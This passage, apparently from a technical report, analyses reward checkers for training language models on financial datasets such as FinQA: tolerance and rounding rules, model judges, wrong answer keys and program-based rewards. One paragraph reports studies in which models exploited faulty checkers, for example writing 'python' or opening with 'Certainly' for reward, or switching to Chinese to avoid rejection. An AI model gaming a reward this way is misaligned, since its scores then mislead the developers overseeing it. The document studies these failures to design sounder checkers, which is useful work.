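So the relative error equals the wrong answer. The 1.96% in the growth question is 1.96% below the right answer, and the 9.07% for gaming revenue is 9.07% too low. A checker with relative tolerance t rewards the wrong base whenever g ÷ (1 + g) is at most t, which is true for growth up to t ÷ (1 − t). For a decline of size d, the relative error is d ÷ (1 − d), so the checker rewards the wrong base for declines up to t ÷ (1 + t).

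With a rounding rule, what matters instead is the absolute gap, g − h = g² ÷ (1 + g), which shrinks with the square of the growth rate when growth is slow. The table below gives the largest growth rate at which an answer computed with the wrong base still passes, assuming for the rounding rules that the growth rate equals the key exactly.

| Comparison rule | Wrong base passes up to | Example at or near the limit |
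|---|---|---|
| within 0.2% of the key | 0.2% growth | 0.1996% for 0.2% |
| within 1% | 1.01% growth | 0.99% for 1% |
| within 2% | 2.04% growth | 1.96% for 2% |
| rounds to a key with two decimals | 0.70% growth | 0.695% for 0.70% |
| rounds to a key with one decimal | 2.2% growth | 2.15% for 2.2% |
| rounds to a whole percent | 7% growth | 6.54% for 7% |

The last row shows a serious problem. Growth of a few percent a year is ordinary for a large company, so a dataset with keys in whole percents would reward answers that use the wrong base on many of its growth questions. The 1% margin that Tang and colleagues criticised does much less damage here than the rounding rule in the two prompts, but it does more damage on the bond. A single tolerance for a whole dataset will therefore be too loose for some questions and too tight for others.

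Forgiving factors of 100 is a different kind of mistake, because the checker does so only if someone writes a rule for it. An answer that is 100 times too large has a relative error of 9,900%, and one that is 100 times too small has an error of 99%, so no sensible tolerance would accept either. The rule mostly rewards unit errors, such as reporting a change of 25 basis points (0.25%) as 25%.

The same rule can also, in rare cases, reward a wrong formula. Suppose a model divides the new value by the old one but forgets to subtract 1, so it answers 1 + g instead of g. The checker accepts this as a factor-of-100 difference if 1 + g = 100g, which happens when g = 1/99, or about 1.01%. With a tolerance of 1%, it accepts the wrong answer for growth from 1.00% to 1.02%. A developer can ignore a range this narrow but still has to handle the basis-point case.

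Ignoring the sign does more harm. When a value falls by d, the correct change is −d, but a model that subtracts in the wrong order and divides by the right base gets +d. The relative error is 200% whatever the size of the decline, yet a checker that compares absolute values would mark the answer correct. It would accept either a 5.81% rise or a 5.81% fall in the cost of revenue.

A model that mixes up the two years instead computes the change from the new value to the old one and gets +d ÷ (1 − d). If the sign is ignored, the relative error is d ÷ (1 − d), the same as for the wrong base. For the cost of revenue, the model would answer 6.17%, which a checker with a 1% margin would reject, but the same checker would accept the model's answer for any decline below 0.99%.

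If a question asks for a "decline" but the figure rose, the right response is a negative decline or a remark that there was none, and noticing this takes a little financial judgment. A checker that ignores signs gives a model that assumed a decline and reported the size of the change the same reward as one that noticed the rise.

### Letting a model decide

A model judge needs no parser. It can match $46.18 billion to 46184055450.1 and handle formats that nobody anticipated. It also costs more to run, it can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers, and its verdicts may depend on how its instructions are worded.

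Liu and colleagues measured this last effect. They took 100 examples from FinQA and had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge whether each answer matched its key. They ran each of five prompt versions five times, which gave 500 verdicts per prompt and judge. The figures show how often the verdicts disagreed with human labels.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| answers, then rules | 2.8% | 0.4% |
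| rules, then answers | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| question and answers, then rules | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| rules, then question and answers | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| answers, then rules, in Chinese | 5.2% | 1.6% |

The rules were the same throughout, so the change in Qwen's disagreement from 0.4% to 9.6% came from the layout, the language and the presence of the question. Showing the question made both models worse judges, and both broke the required output format more often, in up to 3.6% of cases. Liu and colleagues found that this happened mostly with long texts and suggest that the extra length caused it. Alternatively, a judge that sees the question may start to solve it and then grade against its own result instead of the key.

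The best prompt hides the question from the judge, which can then apply the written rules more reliably. But without the question, the judge has to guess at anything the rules leave out, such as whether a bare 5.81 means a rise or a fall, or whether 125,843 is in thousands or millions.

The 0.4% error rate is also probably too low, because Liu and colleagues picked this combination as the best of ten on the same examples they used to measure it. The rate amounts to two wrong verdicts out of 500, and since the same 100 examples were each judged five times, both could concern a single example. Liu and colleagues did not report how many errors were wrong answers accepted and how many were right answers rejected, which matters a great deal for a reward. The rewards in Fin-R1's training also came from a different judge model, Qwen2.5-Max.

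Agreement with human labels shows that a judge applies a rule as people do, but it doesn't show that the rule is sound. For example, a judge that follows the prompt perfectly accepts 1.96% as a match for 2%.

The test included no rule-based checker, so it can't show whether rules or a judge work better. For plain numeric answers, though, the case for rules seems strong. A program gives the same verdict every time, anyone can read it to see what it accepts, and a developer can fix one mistake without causing several more. A judge's main advantage is that it tolerates odd formats, but a clear format instruction prevents most of those. Jiang and colleagues use both in their evaluation. A program compares the answers, and GPT-5.5 reviews only the ambiguous cases.

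### A specification and its tests

A checker for financial training data could follow these rules:

1. The question states the unit, the scale and the number of decimals. It asks for a "percentage change, negative for a decrease" and never for a "decline", so that the model has to work out the direction.
2. The key stores an unrounded value with its unit and scale. For FinQA, running the annotated program recovers this value, so the key for gaming revenue becomes 9.97778% instead of 9.98%.
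3. The response puts a single quantity in a marked field. A range or a second candidate scores 0.
4. The checker reads the sign (including parentheses), the scale word and the unit before it deletes any symbols. A bare number takes the unit that the question asked for, and a wrong currency scores 0.
5. The response shows at least the requested number of decimals and lies within half a unit of the last requested decimal from the unrounded key. The checker forgives no factor of ten and no wrong sign.
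6. Before training, a script computes the likely wrong answers to each question, such as growth on the wrong base or with the years swapped. If one falls within the tolerance, the developer asks for more decimals or drops the question.
7. Answers that the parser can't read score 0 and go into a log. A model judge sorts the log, and a person checks a sample of its verdicts.

Rule 5 uses an absolute margin, which also works when the key is zero and a relative error would require dividing by zero. It requires decimals, so it rejects "2%" even from a model that did everything right. Without that requirement, though, a model that divided by 1,020 could round its 1.96% to 2%, which would hide the error. The model needs a few examples of the format before training starts. Otherwise it may never write "2.00%", and then every response in the group fails.

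The tests below cover the mistakes in this section. Each wrong verdict that turns up in the log should become another test.

| Unrounded key and requested form | Response | Verdict | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, as a percentage to two decimals | 2.00% | accept | the ordinary case |
| same | 2.00 | accept | bare number in the requested unit |
| same | 2% | reject | too few decimals |
| same | 1.96% | reject | wrong base |
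| same | 0.02% | reject | factor of 100 |
| same | 0.02 | reject | fraction instead of a percentage |
| same | 2.00% or 1.96% | reject | two candidates |
| 9.97778%, to two decimals | 9.978% | accept | more decimals than requested |
| −5.8097%, to two decimals | (5.81)% | accept | parentheses as a minus sign |
| same | 5.81% | reject | wrong direction |
| $46,184,055,450.1, in billions to two decimals | $46.18 billion | accept | scale word |
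| same | $46,184 million | accept | equivalent scale |
| same | $46.18 million | reject | wrong scale |
| same | €46.18 billion | reject | wrong currency |
| 0.25%, to two decimals | 25 basis points | accept | equivalent unit |
| same | 25% | reject | basis points read as percent |
| 854.466, to three decimals | 851.299 | reject | conceptual error within 1% |
| 0%, to two decimals | 0.00% | accept | key of zero |

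## Wrong answer keys and errors of the checker

A checker can pass all of those tests and still reward wrong answers, because some answer keys are wrong. It then gives full reward to a model that repeats the annotator's mistake and none to a model that answers correctly. Errors in a few percent of the keys do little harm to training if they are scattered, but they do more if they follow a pattern or if a developer selects questions in a way that concentrates them.

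### How often the keys are wrong

Tang and colleagues re-annotated four test or validation sets before adding their own questions. CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA are versions of FinQA and TAT-QA with Python solutions, and FinCode is a small set of finance problems.

| Set | Questions | Wrong answer | Unclear or unsolvable question | Revised in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 6.9% | 7.3% | 14.2% |
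| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 6.6% | 3.1% | 9.7% |
| FinCode | 47 | 12.8% | 2.1% | 14.9% |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 7.5% | 22.5% | 30.0% |

Across the four sets, 95 of 1,330 questions (7.1%) had a wrong answer and another 113 needed rewording. After the revision, DeepSeek-V3's score on CodeFinQA rose from 61.76% to 85.41%, probably mostly because of the new format instructions. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, went from 0.9 points (7 questions) behind V3 to 2.0 points (16 questions) ahead. This reversal could be due to chance. The FinanceMath results are better evidence that flawed questions obscure real differences between models. R1 gained 12.5 points and V3 gained 1, which widened R1's lead from 12.5 points to 24, although the marking rules changed there too.

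Other reviewers blame the keys less. In *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 FinQA questions that their GPT-4 system had got wrong and attributed 7 of the errors to the key or the question. The system answered 75% of the test questions correctly, so the defects they found would affect under 2% of all questions. But they favored the key in doubtful cases. In one case, lease obligations fell from $148 million to $124 million and the question asked for the "variation". The system answered −24 and the key was 24, which they counted as a logical error by the system. Reviewing only the system's errors also misses any bad key that the system happened to match.

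Aiera, a company that analyses financial transcripts and documents, started checking FinQA after GPT-4 Turbo scored zero on 100 questions under exact matching. The model had written explanations instead of bare numbers, but some of the answer keys also contained wrong calculations, and some questions used "portion", "ratio" and "proportion" interchangeably. Aiera then verified 91 test questions by hand but did not report how many keys it changed. The corrected set, hosted on Hugging Face, includes a question that asks for a "decimal proportion", with the key 0.03, and another that asks for a percentage, with the key 14.46. Aiera's own article makes an error when explaining these terms, giving 30 green balls out of 100 as 3% instead of 30%.

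Two audits from 2026 cover newer datasets. One of them, Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it*, applied fixed rules to FinanceBench's 150 public questions about company filings. The release stores each answer in two files. For 15 of the 51 answers that can be compared numerically, the numbers in the two files differ by a factor of exactly 100, for example 1.9% in one and 0.019 in the other.

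The Agentic Analyst, a newsletter by a former hedge fund analyst, reports that the answer key is wrong for 2.2% of the questions in FinRetrieval, mostly because of slips such as transposed digits. It also reports problems in 12% of BigFinanceBench's public questions, including a calculation that paid fund managers more than the fund had earned. The figure for a third set, FrontierFinance, was 74%, but its keys are long lists of required statements, so the result is weak evidence about numeric keys. Because the author works for a competitor, he or she had two models re-judge 73 of the flagged FrontierFinance keys, mixed with 20 unflagged ones, without telling the models which were flagged. Both models found a problem in 67 of the flagged keys and in 5 of the others, which suggests that the flags were mostly fair.

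For the older numeric datasets, it seems reasonable to estimate that 5% to 7% of answer keys are wrong and that at least as many other questions are unclear. These figures come from test and validation questions. Rewards come from training questions, which usually get less checking, so their keys are unlikely to be more accurate.

### What the defects look like

The table collects examples from these reviews. The last column gives the answer that a careful reader could defend.

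| Defect | Example | Stored answer | Defensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong calculation | yield on a bond, with the coupon taken on the purchase price instead of the face value | 3.77% | 8.71% |
| unsolvable question | debt due in 2006, from a table that starts in 2007 | a number | none |
| unclear measure | the "change" in cost of revenue from 51,896 to 48,881 | −5.81 | −3,015 or −5.81% |
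| missing sign | the "variation" in lease obligations from 148 to 124 | 24 | −24 |
| inconsistent unit | a percentage question in FinanceBench | 1.9% and 0.019 | 1.9% |
| disputable reading | taxable income from selling discounted shares | $4,200 | $3,000 or $4,200 |

The stored answer to the bond question, 3.77%, was wrong, and it also didn't match the annotated program, which gives 1.99% when run as printed. Tang and colleagues fixed this item properly, but they introduced a new mistake when they repaired the debt question. The revised question asks about debt due in 2011 "as of December 31, 2011", while the table shows the position at the end of 2006.

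The question about discounted shares is one of the 908 new ones, which experts had checked. An employee buys 200 shares "at a purchase price of $40 per share" under a plan with a 15% discount and sells them at $55. The answer key subtracts the discount from the $40, which gives an income of $4,200. DeepSeek-R1 treated $40 as the price actually paid and got $3,000. Tang and colleagues list this as the model's error, but R1's reading is at least as natural. An analyst would ask which price was meant, and a reward based on this key can only train a model to guess the way the annotator did.

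### When the errors are random

Wrong keys and faulty comparison rules both produce errors in two directions. Let α be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer (a false positive), and β the probability that it rejects a right one (a false negative). Let r be the reward that the answer deserves, 1 or 0. A right answer then earns 1 − β on average and a wrong one earns α. One formula covers both cases:

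expected reward = α + (1 − α − β) × r

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use this model to compare results from 58 studies. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers (α) and rejects 10% of right ones (β), a right answer earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.05, which shrinks the difference from 1 to 0.85. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant α, and divides by the spread, which rescales the signal. As long as α and β sum to less than 1, right answers still earn more on average, and training pushes in the right direction with less force. If they sum to exactly 1, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if they sum to more than 1, it favours wrong answers.

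Real checkers differ a lot on this measure. In one study in the survey, a rule-based checker for the MATH-500 mathematics test rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which preserves 90% of the signal. A model judge on the same test rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which preserves 50%.

Random errors also add noise that doesn't show up in the average. Suppose all eight responses in a group are right and the checker rejects each with 10% probability. The group should produce no update, but there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that the checker rejects at least one response. If it rejects exactly one, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. These unwanted updates cancel out over many groups, but they make training less efficient.

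Several experiments show how much random error the rewards can contain before training suffers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, on 374 short programming tasks, with rewards from three tests per task. For each group of responses, they reversed every test result with probability p. They then evaluated the model on 90 other tasks with correct tests.

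Without errors, the model scored 89.0%. With p between 5% and 20%, it stayed within 1 point of that score, and it lost 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty (at 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8). At 40% and above, the score dropped substantially.

The reason is simple. Reversing all rewards in a group turns each advantage A into −A, so the expected advantage is

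(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At p = 30%, the average push still points the right way, with 40% of its strength. Errors in individual responses did more damage than errors that reversed whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4% with single responses reversed, 89.1% with whole groups reversed, and 90.0% with no errors, though there were few training runs. The stray penalties described above may explain the difference, because reversing a whole unanimous group leaves it unanimous and so creates none.

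Results from mathematics are similar but depend on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the rewards reversed on 30% of questions.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from finance, though not for numeric keys. It tested model judges that scored open-ended answers in medicine, law and finance against written criteria. On average, one cheap judge produced 95% of the improvement that the best judge did, at about 1% of the grading cost of the expensive reference judges. A very weak judge pushed the smallest model well below its starting score on the medical tasks. A developer can therefore tolerate a judge that is sometimes wrong, as long as it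 is not too weak.

### When the errors repeat

Unlike these random errors, a wrong key gives the same wrong verdict on every pass. In the programming experiment, the errors were drawn at random again each time a task came up, so over many passes right answers still earned more reward than wrong ones.

The formula shows what this does to a single question. Right answers always fail, so β = 1. If a share m of the wrong answers match the key, α = m, and the factor becomes

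1 − α − β = 1 − m − 1 = −m

When a question's answer key is wrong, the training signal from that question can never push the model towards the correct answer. The signal is zero if no response matches the key, and otherwise it pushes the model towards the mistake, even if the dataset's average error rates look low.

If six of eight responses to the lease question give −24 and two give 24, only the two wrong ones match the key, so training makes the model more likely to omit the minus sign. If the key were a typo such as 42, all eight responses would probably fail and the group would provide no training signal. A wrong key therefore reinforces a mistake when the model sometimes makes it, and otherwise mostly wastes computing power.

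If many answer keys share a mistake, a model can learn it as a general rule. For example, if annotators regularly left out the minus sign when a question used a word such as "variation", a model could earn more reward by doing the same, and would then do so on questions outside the dataset. Test questions by the same annotators would not reveal the problem, because leaving out the sign would earn points there too.

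Some answer-key conventions are harmless once a developer knows about them. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), 58% to 61% of the answers marked correct on FinQA passed only because the checker accepted percentages where the key had decimal fractions. A checker without that conversion would reject more than half of the right answers at first. The model would soon learn to write 0.0998 instead of 9.98%, which would raise its score steeply without making it any better at finance.

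*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested deliberately faulty checkers on simple tasks and found that the overall error rate did not predict the outcome. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a checker that also rewarded any response containing "python" drove accuracy down to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When the checker rewarded responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy plateaued at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Models also learned to avoid false negatives, in one case by answering in Chinese because the checker rejected English. No known financial answer key has a loophole this crude, so these results show how checker errors can harm training but give little indication of how much harm to expect from financial keys.

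Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong mathematics answers came within 5% of one trained on right answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked those supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% were right. They removed these and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, whose answer keys were all wrong. The model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than it did when trained with clean keys, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

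The wrong keys in that experiment were the model's own mistakes, so it could easily reproduce them. Using random integers as keys was even worse and lowered the model's score below where it started, presumably because the model was then rewarded only for lucky matches. Such a drop shouldn't happen with a dataset where most keys are right.

The accuracy loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Real annotation errors also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 questions in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and models trained on the original version were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one. But that 62% error rate is far higher than the rate in FinQA or TAT-QA. If wrong keys have the same effect in finance as in mathematics, a dataset with 7% wrong keys would lower a model's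 accuracy by about one point. That makes wrong keys a moderate problem for a developer who trains on a whole dataset.

### Why hard questions have worse keys

Many developers select training questions that a strong model gets wrong, which raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 both selected hard questions this way for their reward-based training.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5%) have wrong keys. A strong model answers all 50 correctly but is marked wrong because its answers don't match the keys. It also gets 10% of the other 950 wrong, or 95 questions. If a developer keeps only the 145 questions marked wrong, the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 34%.

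In general, if a share e of the keys are wrong and the model misses all of those plus a share m of the rest, the share of wrong keys among its misses is

e ÷ (e + (1 − e) × m)

| Model misses, where the key is right | 2% of keys wrong | 5% wrong | 7% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 12% | 16% |
| 20% | 9% | 21% | 27% |
| 10% | 17% | 34% | 43% |
| 5% | 29% | 51% | 60% |
| 2% | 51% | 72% | 79% |

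Wrong answer keys become a bigger problem as models improve. If 5% of a dataset's keys are wrong and a model misses only 2% of the questions with correct keys, most of the questions that appear hard for the model have wrong keys.

The 16.4% in Zhu and Kang's study is a real case of this effect, since the "wrong" answers were those a checker had rejected. More than half of the 16.4% came from keys that listed only one of several valid answers, and the rest came from failures to recognise equivalent forms. Gupta and Joshi cite a higher figure from a review of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were right. Most of these mistaken rejections were checker errors caused by differences in language, formatting or notation.

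The figure from FinQA is lower than the formula predicts. If 5% of the keys were wrong, they would account for about 20% of the misses of a system that misses a quarter of all questions, but Khatuya and colleagues blamed the key or the question for only 7%. They may have been too lenient toward the dataset, or fewer than 5% of FinQA's test keys may be wrong. Their system also saw FinQA training examples in its prompts, so it may have picked up some of the annotators' habits and reproduced some wrong keys. The formula assumes that a model never does this, so it gives an upper limit.

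Some developers instead select questions on which the model being trained matches the key only some of the time, since only mixed groups produce an update. This removes many wrong keys, but they are the less harmful ones. Suppose that 30 of the 50 wrong keys are typos that no response matches, and that the other 20 repeat a mistake the model makes in a quarter of its attempts. The selection removes the typos because they produce unanimous groups. On any given pass, about 18 of the other 20 produce a mixed group of eight responses, and each of those groups reinforces the mistake.

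### Finding the bad keys

Changing the algorithm doesn't fix the problem of wrong answer keys, so the developer has to repair the keys. Zhu and Kang tested five modifications of GRPO with half of the keys wrong. All five did about as well as plain GRPO and scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than training on clean keys. Some methods correct the reward for known error rates, but they assume that the errors don't depend on the question.

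Scripts can find some defects with little effort. Running each annotated program and comparing the result with the stored answer would have caught the bond question. Comparing the files in a release would have caught the factor-of-100 discrepancy in FinanceBench. A script can also flag percentage questions whose key is below 1. Tesseract Academy found 4 such keys among 16 percentage questions. A person still has to check flagged keys because some may be correct, such as a growth rate of 0.5%.

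The selection effect makes the remaining defects easier to find. In the example with 1,000 questions, a person who reads only the 145 missed ones finds all 50 wrong keys with about a seventh of the work. Dropping all 145 without reading them would take even less work, but it would also remove the 95 hard questions with right keys, which are the most useful for training.

In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), several models answered every question before the main test, and the researchers read each case that the judge had marked wrong and corrected the key if the annotator was at fault. They warn that annotators easily confuse a division's figures with the whole company's, and that a search of the report can return half of a table but miss the header or a footnote on the previous page.

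Using several models from different developers makes the flags more reliable, especially where the models agree and their answer differs from the key, but their agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models used as judges provided about as much independent information as two. The two models in The Agentic Analyst's check mostly agreed on which of the 73 flagged keys had problems, but one classified 54 as keys that would make a correct answer fail and the other only 29. A person therefore has to open the filing and decide, preferably without knowing which of the two answers is the key.

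The developer also needs a random sample that includes questions the models were marked right on, because a wrong key never shows up as a miss if the models share the annotator's mistake. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test on long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. The paper describes this method as efficient but acknowledges that it did not measure the overall error rate. A random sample of 200 questions with 14 wrong keys would put the rate at 7%, give or take 3.5 points.

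If the filing settles the matter, the developer can correct the key. If the question allows two readings, the wording has to change. Some cases will remain unresolved. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* left about 95 disputed keys unchanged because they could not be proved wrong. That is reasonable for a public test, where changing a key affects everyone's scores, but a developer choosing training questions can leave such cases out.

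## Rewarding a program instead of a number

FinQA stores the annotator's calculation for each question as a short program, along with the final number. A developer can have the model write a program too, and reward it for producing the right number, for matching the annotator's method, or for both. Running the program prevents arithmetic errors, but the model still has to choose the figures and the formula. Rewarding only the number can credit a program that reaches the right result with the wrong figures or formula, and rewarding a match with the annotator's method can penalise a Valid program that takes a different approach.

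### FinQA's ten operations

The language has six mathematical operations: add, subtract, multiply, divide, exp (for powers) and greater (which compares two numbers). Four more work on a whole table row and return its sum, average, maximum or minimum. An argument can be a number from the page, a constant, a row name or the result of an earlier step. Results are numbered from zero, so #0 is the result of the first step. The program for the growth question is:

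`subtract(1020, 1000), divide(#0, 1000)`

The first step gives 20 and the second gives 0.02.

Converting units takes a step of its own. One FinQA question asks what percentage a revolving credit facility of $945.5 million is of a total facility of $1.4 billion. The annotated program first converts the total to millions:

`multiply(1.4, const_1000), divide(945.5, #0)`

This gives 67.5%. The best model Chen and colleagues trained instead wrote `divide(945.5, const_1000)`, which gives 94.6%. That program runs without an error but never uses the size of the total facility.

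The models of 2021 needed to write programs to answer these questions. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the best model that wrote programs got 61.24% of the questions right, while a similar model that wrote the number directly got 0.3%.

### Two ways to score a program

Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which running the model's program gives the number in the answer key. Program accuracy is the share on which the model's program is equivalent to the annotated one. To test equivalence, Chen and colleagues replace the arguments in both programs with symbols and check whether the resulting formulas are mathematically the same. So a + b matches b + a, and the order of independent steps doesn't matter.

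The two finance professionals who answered 200 FinQA questions also wrote programs. Their execution accuracy averaged 91.16% and their program accuracy 87.49%. The 3.67-point gap means that on about 7 of the 200 questions, a professional reached the right number with a program that didn't match the reference program. Chen and colleagues note that execution accuracy counts lucky answers as right, while program accuracy counts some valid alternatives as wrong. Valid alternatives seem the more likely explanation for the professionals' gap, because someone who understands a question seldom gets the exact figure by accident.

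Papers also define program accuracy differently. *Generalizing Numerical Reasoning in Table Data through Operation Sketches and Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) counts a program as correct only if its text is identical to the annotated program's, so a program that swaps the two numbers in an addition is marked wrong.

### Equal numbers from unequal programs

The FinQA question about the total value of non-vested shares shows what a reward on the number can miss. The annotated program includes the value per share, which was $42 in both years:

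`multiply(762, 42), multiply(713, 42), subtract(#1, #0), divide(#2, #0)`

The model's program uses only the number of shares:

`subtract(713, 762), divide(#0, 762)`

Both give −6.4%, but only the first measures the change in total value. If the value per share had risen to $45, the total would have gone from 32,004 to 32,085, an increase of 0.25%, but the model's program would still have returned −6.4%.

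Comparing the programs may not catch this either. If the checker gives both 42s the same symbol, that symbol cancels out of the annotated formula and the two programs become equivalent. They differ only if each table cell gets its own symbol.

The question about the net change in tax positions shows the opposite problem. Without the disputed 157, the increases minus the decreases equal 17,290, as does the closing balance of 195,237 minus the opening balance of 177,947. An accountant would accept either method, but a program comparison would reject whichever one the annotator didn't use. The comparison can handle algebra, but it can't take into account that the movements in this table must add up to the difference between the balances.

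Even the growth question has another valid solution: divide the later revenue by the earlier one and subtract 1. If the checker replaces the constant 1 with a symbol, along with the other arguments, this program fails as well.

| Question | Program | Financially valid | Reward on the number | Reward on the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| revenue growth | change ÷ earlier revenue | yes | paid | paid |
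| revenue growth | later ÷ earlier revenue, minus 1 | yes | paid | refused if the 1 becomes a symbol |
| change in value of shares | change in the number of shares | no | paid | depends on the symbols |
| tax positions, without the 157 | closing minus opening balance | yes | paid | refused |
| tax positions, key as stored | increases minus decreases, plus 157 | doubtful | paid | paid |

A model rewarded for the final number can use any method that produces the answer in the key. If the reward instead depends on matching the annotated program, the model is trained to reproduce the annotator's method, including the annotator's mistakes. Neither reward directly checks whether the method suits the question.

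A developer could get closer by rerunning both programs on changed figures. If $45 replaced one of the 42s, the two share programs would give different answers, while valid alternatives would still agree. The programs would have to refer to table cells instead of copying numbers, and the changed table would have to stay consistent. For example, if the increases in tax positions change, the closing balance has to change too.

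### What running the code removes

Tang and colleagues asked the same models to answer FinanceReasoning questions once by reasoning in text and once by writing a Python program, which an interpreter ran.

| Model | Hard, text | Hard, program | Easy, text | Easy, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 83.6% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.4% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.2% | 85.3% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
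| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.5% | 61.8% | 83.5% | 74.9% |

Writing programs raised the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 by about 20 points on hard questions, which have long calculations, but very little on easy ones. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, gained much less. QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model, did worse with programs, presumably because it wrote poor code. Writing programs therefore helps only models that can already write them reliably.

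Tang and colleagues sorted by cause 80 failures in which DeepSeek-R1 was writing programs. They found 32 calculation errors, 21 wrong formulas, 20 misunderstandings of the problem and 7 wrong figures. Calculation errors can occur even when a computer does the arithmetic, because the category includes errors in rounding, unit conversion and signs, all of which the model's program controls. For example, a program may round too early.

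Khatuya and colleagues reviewed 100 FinQA errors and found that 84 were logical errors, while only 9 came from failing to retrieve the right facts. Their system, which uses GPT-4 to write programs, answered 81% of one-step questions correctly but only 52% of those with three or more steps. Even with the right facts, models still make mistakes. When Chen and colleagues gave their model the sentences and table rows that annotators had marked, its execution accuracy rose from 61.24% to only 70.00%.

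Running the code also makes the reward more informative. In the invented group of eight answers to the growth question, one response earned no reward because it divided 20 by 1,000 incorrectly. Running the same calculation as a program would earn the full reward, so differences in reward depend more on the choice of figures and formula.

Rewarding code for running does not replace checking the answer. *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* (2026) trained a model to write code about price charts, with separate rewards for the answer and for efficient execution. Without the answer reward, 89.7% of the code ran but 43.2% of the answers were right. Removing the execution reward instead gave more right answers (50.4%), even though less of the code ran (73.6%).

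### Three designs

Developers can reward a free-form number, the result of an executed program, or a number together with the cells and intermediate steps behind it.

| Design | Arithmetic slip | Wrong formula, right number | Valid method with other cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| free-form number | no reward | full reward | full reward |
| executed program | prevented | full reward | full reward |
| number plus cells and steps | part of the reward | sometimes a smaller reward | part of the reward |

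The third design gives the most detailed feedback but needs the most annotation. Few datasets besides FinQA include both programs and marked evidence, so a developer usually has to create such data with a stronger model.

#### Executed programs as training examples

An execution check can also select examples for distillation. Dong and colleagues did this on TAT-QA in July 2026, without reinforcement learning. They gave a 72-billion-parameter teacher model each question with the annotator's derivation and had it write a Python program. They kept a program only if it ran and produced the number and scale in the answer key, which left 5,190 of 6,603 training questions. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter student to write these programs without the derivations.

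In a second round, the student made five attempts at each question the teacher had failed. It solved 979 of these questions, and Dong and colleagues added the programs that solved them to the training data.

| Model | Exact match on 831 test questions |
|---|---|
| student before training | 46.33% |
| teacher, without derivations | 69.55% |
| teacher, with derivations | 78.46% |
| student after the first round | 84.72% |
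| student after the second round | 87.00% |

The student probably beat its teacher partly because it had learned TAT-QA's conventions, such as stating the scale. It still made 22 errors in the scale alone, 54 in the number alone, and 32 in which both were wrong or missing. An interpreter did all the arithmetic, so most of the wrong numbers must come from choosing the wrong figures or formula, or from rounding.

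Lucky matches are a greater risk in the second round than in the first. The teacher's programs probably followed the annotator's method, because the teacher could see it. The student saw only the question and had five attempts. If an invalid program matched the key 3% of the time, at least one of five invalid programs would match 14% of the time (1 − 0.97⁵). The extra programs don't seem to have done much harm, since the score rose by 2.3 points, or 19 questions. But the student also got another round of training, which may account for some of the gain.

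#### Rewarding the program as well

In *MoFin*, Nguyen, Vo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for the VLSP 2025 challenge on Vietnamese financial questions. The challenge scored both program accuracy and execution accuracy. After supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, they used GRPO with four rewards. Two checked format, one compared the text of the program with the annotated program, and one compared the executed result with the answer key.

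The result earned full credit if it was exact and partial credit if it was within 10%, so a wrong formula can still earn partial credit. This happens even for the growth in gaming revenue, where using the wrong base gives a clearly different number, because the error is just within 10%.

The program reward was too strict. It allowed differences in spacing but not in the order of numbers, although the competition accepted additions with the numbers reordered. Nguyen and colleagues write that they could not list every equivalent program. They tried having a language model judge whether programs were equivalent, but were unsure how reliable it would be at scale.

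Execution accuracy rose from 60.16% before training to 71.45% after SFT and 74.11% after GRPO. It reached 81.95% when the model wrote ten programs per question and submitted the most common one. Voting this way added almost three times as many points as GRPO. Nguyen and colleagues report results only for the four rewards together, so it is unknown how much of GRPO's 2.66-point gain came from the program reward.

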